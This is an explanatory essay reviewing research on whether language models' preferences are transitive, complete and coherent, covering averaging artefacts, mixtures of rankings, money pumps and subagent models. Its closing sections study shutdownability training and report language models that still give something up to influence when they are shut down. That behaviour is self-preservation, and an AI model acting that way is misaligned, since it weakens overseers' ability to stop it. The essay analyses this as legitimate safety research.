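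A model can pass the strictest test of a ranking while responding mainly to the order in which options are listed. If an experimenter always lists loyalty before fairness and liberty, and fairness before liberty, a model that always answers "1" will produce a perfect ranking of the three. Transitivity is necessary for a ranking of values, as Wasson and colleagues say, but it doesn't show whether the ranking reflects values or list order.

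In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek failed with the same cycle, among authority, emotional care and loyalty, and each had it in both orders, which position bias alone can't explain.

With people, experimenters can only estimate choice rates from repeated answers. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, therefore ask for "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt" before anyone calls a person intransitive. Reading a model's probabilities directly removes the sampling error but makes the test very strict. A cycle counts as a failure whether every probability in it is 50.1% or 99%. The paper doesn't report how large the violations were, and it leaves the numerical tolerance for the mixture test blank.

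Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, had reached a much more favourable result. They asked ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to choose between gambles, and tested whether the answers fit a single ranking or a mixture of rankings. Only 11 of 600 tests found substantial evidence of a violation, all in versions trained for chat. But each test combined 20 answers per pair, half with the gambles in each order, and allowed for sampling error. The gambles were also easier to rank than moral offences, since each had just a prize and a probability of winning it.

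### How averaging creates a ranking

Combining answers from both presentation orders, as Song and colleagues did, can itself make the answers look more orderly. Suppose a model sees the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (z, x) and always picks the first option. Its answers form a cycle, and reversing the options in each pair produces the opposite cycle. In the combined answers, the model chooses each option in a pair half the time. An equal mixture of any ranking and its reverse would produce the same rates.

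The average of two mixtures of rankings is always another mixture, so averaging sets of answers that pass the mixture test always gives a set that passes. But sets that fail can average to one that passes. Averaging also pulls conflicting answers towards 50%, where the mixture test is easy to pass.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets and repeated the tests. Four of the five models now fitted both a weak ordering and a mixture, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averaged set passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 individual sets did. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that models from four companies share a moral hierarchy.

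The paper reports that these average rankings match none of the individual sets. Its own table shows that this is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not of GPT-5.2, the most consistent model. GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders, so its average isn't purely an artefact.

The models may also agree simply because they respond to how severe each act is. In all six blocks, the human raters who scored the descriptions judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty. In the fourth, for example, they gave 3.2 out of 5 to a driver who swerves to hit a squirrel and 1.9 to a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rivals. A model that responded only to severity would therefore put the same categories at the top and bottom.

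Averaging can also create a cycle. The paper's example has two sets, each of which follows one ranking.

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | x, y, z |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | y, z, x |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | None (a cycle) |

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. Davis-Stober and colleagues (2016) suggested that some reported violations of rationality may be artefacts of averaging. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, defended the violations they had found in a perception task.

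Averaging over both orders of the options, as Buchanan and Foster did, is a reasonable way to correct for a constant position bonus, but the average may not describe any answer a user could get.

### A mixture of orderings

A language model may give inconsistent answers because each one comes from one of a few complete rankings. Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young proposed this explanation in September 2026, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They compare a language model, which has learned from millions of writers with incompatible values, to a parliament in which a different faction may win each vote.

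They gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items:

- choosing the funnier of two jokes
- choosing which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
- choosing the US city with the larger population
- choosing the isotope with the longer half-life

The models compared every pair of items many times, with four wordings, both orders and random letters as labels. Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking could explain the choices:

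1. They ordered the items by their average win rates.
2. For every three items, they measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For the earlier rates of 73%, 73% and 60%, the shortfall is 13 percentage points.
3. They compared the average shortfall with simulated choices from a single ranking, in which a larger gap in average win rate never makes the better item less likely to win.

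The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. The size of the excess varied widely. In a typical fixed condition, it was 9.2 points for OLMo 3 (7B) on the car dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 (35B) on city populations. An excess that small matters little in practice and could come from the test itself, which approximates utilities with average win rates.

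Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. They include Mazeika and colleagues' model among those ruled out, but that model lets the noise differ between items, so a single ranking can produce such shortfalls, as in the example of the unfamiliar airline.

A cycle in the majority choices would rule out that model too. The paper shows one from GPT-OSS (20B), which tended to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But the average shortfall combines cycles with milder violations, so we can't tell from it how much of the shortfall unequal noise could explain.

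Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the model draws ranking k with probability π_k. It then tosses a coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows a Bradley–Terry model with that ranking's utilities u_k:

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(u_k(i) − u_k(j))))].

They summarised the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 3 if three share it equally. In data from people who had judged the same car dilemmas, three rankings had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, giving an effective number of about 2.6. The ranking with the most weight favoured saving children and pregnant women, and the second favoured saving doctors, executives and people who obey the law.

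| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

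An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly. The highest numbers are also uncertain, because in tests on artificial data the method became less accurate with five rankings.

The factual tasks show that several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. Denver was the 19th-largest US city, but two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1's answers put it third and the dominant one put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". They interpret the rankings in the car dilemmas as competing values, but the fitting method doesn't distinguish values from confusion.

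A mixture also does not account for all the violations. The program fitted a single ranking to OLMo's answers about half-lives, even though their excess shortfall, 7.7 points, was one of the largest. It also fitted a single ranking to Gemma 4's answers to the car dilemmas, which had an excess of 3.3 points.

The best evidence for mixtures comes from a prediction test. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the rest. In most cases it did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses, and its advantage was largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives. They didn't compare it with the most important alternative, a single ranking with unequal noise.

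### Why the mixture results seem to conflict

Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets could come from a mixture, while Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predict choices better than a single ranking. Both findings can be right, because a mixture can fail to match the choices exactly and still be the best available approximation. Suppose a language model picks x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% and x over z 95%. These rates fail the exact test, since 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is greater than 1. But a mixture can produce rates of 98%, 98% and 96%, each within one percentage point of the model's. At least three of Wasson and colleagues' eight decisive orderings failed the mixture test, although the models that produced them followed one ranking almost all the time.

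Wasson and colleagues tested each order of the options separately, whereas Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over both orders and four wordings. If a model follows one ranking when the options are in their original order and nearly the opposite ranking when they are reversed, as Grok did, the pooled answers will look like an equal mixture of two rankings. A user who always lists the options in the same order would see only one of those rankings.

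Reasoning may also matter. Wasson and colleagues turned it off, but several of the models in Chawla and colleagues' study reason before they answer. Different chains of reasoning could lead the same model to different rankings, and first-token probabilities can't capture that variation.

A study that applied both methods to the same models and items could settle much of this. Researchers would fit mixtures separately for each wording and order, and report how far the rates are from the nearest mixture, not just whether they pass. They would also compare the mixture's predictions with those of a single ranking with unequal noise. If the mixture predicted better only when the wording and order varied, the extra rankings probably came from the prompts.

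They should also ask several questions in one session, since asking one question per session can't always distinguish a mixture of rankings from coin tosses. Suppose a model uses the ranking A, B, C, D in half its sessions and D, C, B, A in the other half. If each session includes all six pairs, its answers should match one of those two rankings, which coin tosses would do in only about 3% of sessions. The model's ability to see its earlier answers could explain why each session produces a consistent ranking, but not why the same two of the 24 possible rankings recur.

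## What forced choice hides about gaps in preferences

A model that has no preference between two outcomes must still answer "A" or "B" when those are the only answers allowed. Its answers may follow one ranking or several, but they can't show that it ranks every pair.

Suppose the first travel assistant, which ranks only A+ above A and B+ above B, has to pick a flight from every pair, and picks the lower fare when it has no preference. Its answers always follow the ranking A+, A, B+, B. A utility function equal to minus the fare predicts every answer. Repeating the questions, swapping the order of the flights or taking €10 off one fare won't reveal that the assistant has no preference between some of the flights.

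If a preference is just a disposition to choose, forced choice hides no gap. But a habit of picking cheap flights and a real preference for them can lead to different behaviour in other situations. An assistant that prefers A to B might pay €1 to swap B for A. One that picks A only when it must pick would have no reason to pay, and might hand the decision back to the client if it could. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls "The agent has to choose something" a bad argument for completeness, because the choice may be arbitrary.

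### Measures that go by the name of completeness

The habit would not show up in the decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues measure, or in the share of probability on the allowed answers that Buchanan and Foster measure. The assistant would get a perfect score on both, although it has no ranking for four of its six pairs. A model with a complete ranking could lose points on the second measure just because it often begins its answers with "Sure".

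The procedure in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* discards any answer that doesn't match one of the two labels. Many of the discarded answers may just be badly formatted. But if a model declined most questions, its remaining answers could look as complete as those of a model that never declined.

Buchanan and Foster argue that a forced answer is the right thing to study when a user gives an incomplete instruction and the model replies without reasoning first. That is a good reason to use forced choice to predict such replies, but forced answers don't show whether a ranking produced them.

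Forced choices can be evidence against complete preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some options may not be comparable. They show that an instrumental variable can be used to refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and they apply their methods to the 2018 elections in Ohio. Roughly, an instrument is a factor that has no bearing on how good the options are. If it still changes people's choices, strict preferences over every pair can't fully explain those choices. For a language model, the order of the options might serve as an instrument. But the order would also affect choices when the model is indifferent, so the argument works only if exact ties are rare.

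### Letting models decline to choose

Someone might not want to choose for at least two reasons. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) imagine a person who can save either their mother or 1,000 strangers from a runaway trolley. Two strong priorities conflict, and the person may have no settled way to weigh them. If the choice is instead between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, no priority applies. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model and its relatives are the special case in which this distinction doesn't affect behaviour and all indecision becomes noise.

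Flanigan and Si also simulated people who resolve their indecision at random, with a bias or by a fixed order of priorities. A program that learned from these forced answers became much less accurate on some measures and slightly less on others. When the simulated people could report indecision, the program needed considerably fewer questions, because these reports also give information about how someone weighs their priorities. These results come from simulated people, and Flanigan and Si didn't test whether language models report indecision reliably.

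*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of picking one. These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's responses. When the same values conflicted in concrete dilemmas, versions of Mistral 3 (8B) almost always gave neutral answers, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 usually made a choice.

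Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the abstract values with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
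| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The second row suggests that the preferences that models state without being forced to choose are the ones that carry over to concrete cases, and that forced choice mixes them with weaker answers. The third row is harder to interpret because the rankings leave out neutral answers. If a model is neutral about 90% of the 120 possible pairs, the 12 that remain are too few to connect 16 values, so a low correlation may just reflect a lack of data.

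The neutral answers aren't all gaps, either. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on which truth and whose privacy, so a respondent who could rank every concrete case might still answer "Depends". Developers may also have trained some models to hedge on moral questions. A better protocol would follow up on the neutral answers:

1. Ask about each pair in both orders and several wordings, with "no preference" as a third answer.
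2. Include pairs in which one option is better in every respect. If a model answers "no preference" to these, it is probably hedging.
3. When a model reports no preference between A and B, find slightly better versions, A+ and B+, that it reliably prefers to the originals.
4. Apply the small-improvement test in both directions, by asking about A+ and B, and about A and B+, to tell a gap from indifference.
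5. If there is a gap, make the improvements larger until a preference appears, which measures its width.

If only one improvement leads to a clear choice, the model may have had a slight preference that it didn't report. The seven-step ladders in *Incoherent Values?* would suit steps 3 to 5, since they already contain graded improvements. In that study the models had to choose every time, so a flat stretch in a curve could mean that the model had a gap in its preferences, broke ties by habit or didn't attend to the change.

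The controls in step 2 matter because offering another answer can bias a model too. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models other people's rankings, some of them incomplete, and asked questions that the rankings didn't always settle. The option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unranked pairs, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose it when the answer followed from the ranking.

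Without that option, the models often filled the gaps themselves. Asked to compare two bundles when neither was better item by item, all four nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when the other contained 20 items. They seldom mentioned that they were assuming this. These errors concern other people's preferences, so they don't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps. They matter for an assistant that books flights for a client who hasn't ranked all the flights.

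### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Perhaps a more capable model would have to close the gaps in its preferences, because an agent with gaps can lose money. Suppose the assistant holds A+, the nine-hour flight at €190. A broker offers to swap it for B, and the assistant accepts because it has no preference between the two. The broker then offers A in exchange for B, and the assistant accepts for the same reason. It now has the same nine-hour flight for €10 more.

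Ruth Chang suggested this kind of money pump in 1997. It is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences, where the stamp collector prefers each new stamp to the one she holds. The assistant could refuse either swap without acting against its preferences. Johan Gustafsson, who defends the case for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), accepts that this pump isn't a plausible way to exploit anyone, since the broker might end up merely trading B for A+.

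Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule would have protected Ann and Ben from a similar pair of swaps. Under it, once the assistant has given up A+, it must refuse A and keep B. The rule could conflict with the assistant's preferences only if every remaining option were worse than something it had turned down. But an agent that knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences would have foreseen this and kept the better option.

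The rule doesn't cover the reverse case. Suppose the assistant holds A, and the broker offers to trade it B for A, then A+ for B. If the assistant refuses the first trade, it keeps A when it could have had A+. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley therefore extends the rule to whole plans. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence has a better result, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

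*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent with a similar rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when chance events affect which options it reaches. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference (Suzumura's condition).

### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson objects that such rules give weight to sunk costs. Once A+ is gone, the assistant can have only A or B, and it has no preference between them. A flight it can no longer book shouldn't affect the choice. He concludes that the mistake must be the first swap, which a careful assistant would refuse because it can lead to something worse than A+ but not to anything better.

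But a broker can exploit this caution too. In a version of Gustafsson's pump with flights, the assistant holds A+ and knows that four offers are coming. The game ends when it accepts one, and it keeps A+ if it refuses all four. The assistant has no preference between any nine-hour flight and any five-hour flight.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses, it may end with | The cautious assistant |
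|---|---|---|---|
| First | A (€200) | A nine-hour flight at €210, or B+ | Accepts |
| Second | A nine-hour flight at €210 | B+ | May do either |
| Third | B+ (€310) | A+ or B | Accepts |
| Fourth | B (€320) | A+ | May do either |

We work backwards from the fourth offer, where the assistant may keep A+ or take B. At the third, it accepts B+, because refusing could leave it with B, which is worse, and couldn't get it anything better than B+. At the second, it may choose either B+ or a nine-hour flight at €210. At the first, it accepts A, because refusing could leave it with the €210 flight, which is worse, and couldn't get it anything better than A. It therefore pays €10 more for a flight it already had.

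With Thornley's extended rule, the assistant would never plan to end with A, because it could keep A+ by refusing every offer. The dispute is therefore about whether options that are no longer available may affect a choice. Gustafsson's premise that they may not affect it is plausible as a principle of rationality, since it is hard to explain why a lost flight should matter. But it is a poor basis for predicting what machines will do. A designer can program an agent to remember what it has refused, and the agent will do better by its own preferences with the rule than without it.

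Another of Gustafsson's premises is that preferences are irrational if they would force someone into irrationality in even one possible situation, however unlikely. But training puts pressure on an AI system only through the situations it includes, which might never include the four offers above.

### Committees with a veto

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has a utility function and can veto any trade that lowers its utility. For the travel assistant, two members are enough, one valuing an hour at €20 and the other at €50.

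Wentworth takes "no preference" to mean that the agent keeps what it has, whereas an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth for free. His main example is a financial market, which may have no utility function even if every trader in it does, because its behaviour depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders.

The committee is safe from the first pump because the €20 member vetoes swapping A+ for B. But it can miss gains. The €20 member also vetoes swapping A for B, and the €50 member vetoes swapping B for A+, so the committee can't get from A to A+ by way of B, although both members prefer A+ to A.

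Wentworth later changed his mind about these agents. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members would gain by giving up some of their vetoes in advance. Suppose the assistant manages 150 bookings. Fifty clients hold A and will receive an offer of B, and 100 hold B and will receive an offer of A+. With the vetoes in place, no booking changes. The members could instead agree to accept every swap of A for B, and toss one coin to decide whether to accept all the swaps of B for A+ or none of them.

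| | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Agreement, heads | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Agreement, tails | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Agreement, average | 0 | 100 | 50 |

On average, the number of five-hour flights stays the same and 50 clients have A+ instead of A, so both members expect to gain. The agreement also completes the committee's preferences over the three flights. If the coin lands heads, the committee ranks A+ above B and B above A. If it lands tails, the committee ranks both A+ and B above A and never swaps between A+ and B, so a utility function can treat those two as tied.

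The argument requires someone who thinks ahead when making the agreement and a committee that doesn't think ahead when trading. Thornley replied that an agent that foresees the offers can use his rule and needs no agreement, while one that doesn't foresee them won't notice what it has missed and so has no reason to change. Wentworth answered that real agents plan for the future without knowing exactly which trades will come. Thornley responded that they can treat each uncertain future as a lottery and apply the rule to it.

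The gain also depends on the mix of offers. Suppose the assistant must choose A or B without knowing what follows. Half the time choosing B leads to A+, and half the time choosing A leads to B+. The assistant misses an improvement in half the cases whether it commits to A, commits to B or tosses a coin.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is most convincing when something other than the agent does the planning. They suggest that evolution or a training process could shape the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. Thornley agrees that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid, but points out that human designers could also choose to keep the gaps.

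### Does the rule fill the gaps anyway?

One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suspected that Thornley's rule gradually completes the agent's preferences, adding one each time the agent makes an arbitrary choice. This is partly true in the flight example. If the assistant has turned down A+, it will always choose B over A, and if it has turned down B+ instead, it will always choose A over B. No fixed ranking of the four flights predicts both, although a ranking that also took account of past refusals could.

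Petersen proves a limit on this effect. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many unexpected offers it receives, the number of options it can still choose between arbitrarily never falls below the number of classes. The travel assistant has two classes, the nine-hour flights and the five-hour flights, so it can still choose arbitrarily between A+ and B+.

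Wentworth replied that this protects the wrong thing, because an agent that picks a plan arbitrarily at the start and then carries it out behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the same agent might pick a different plan if it faced the same options again, which an agent with a strict preference wouldn't do. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether we want to predict the agent's first choice or how it will react if someone interferes with its plan.

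Thornley also concedes that an agent with a gap between x and y has no reason to keep the gap, since both choices were already acceptable to it. An agent that prefers x to y does have a reason to resist losing that preference, because it would then choose y. So even if money pumps don't force an agent to complete its preferences, its existing preferences may not stop it from doing so.

### Training gaps on purpose

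Thornley wants AI systems to have gaps because an agent that prefers to keep running may resist being shut down. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time. Indifference between different shutdown times wouldn't be enough, because a slightly better result from a later shutdown would turn it into a preference, while a gap can remain after such an improvement.

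Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe a reward designed to produce these gaps. Over a series of runs, the agent earns less for a length it has already chosen. Its best policy is therefore to vary the length at random and to do the task as well as possible at whichever length it picks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the measure of success, called neutrality:

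−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability of length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and about 0.47 if it picks one of them 90% of the time.

A high score, like a 50% choice rate, could reflect either a gap in preferences or indifference, so we would again need the small-improvement test to tell them apart.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (April 2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues reported results for language models and small reinforcement-learning agents. On new test problems, the agents trained this way completed their tasks 11% or 18% better than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. The trained language models had near-maximum scores for usefulness and neutrality. Cullen and colleagues then put the language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could give something up to influence when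 shutdown happened.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row looks much better than the first because it counts only the model's most likely choice. If a model samples its answers, the first row matters more, and Qwen would still give something up to influence its shutdown about 30% of the time.

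A gap alone doesn't stop an agent from giving something up to change when it is shut down. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one that requires a small sacrifice may pick either. Wentworth raised a similar worry in his exchange with Petersen, that an agent that chooses arbitrarily between these outcomes is still choosing whether someone presses its shutdown button. Petersen replied that Thornley's full proposal adds conditions on how the agent treats uncertain outcomes, which remove any reason to give something up to change the odds of shutdown. Researchers would therefore have to show that a trained model meets those conditions as well as having the gap.
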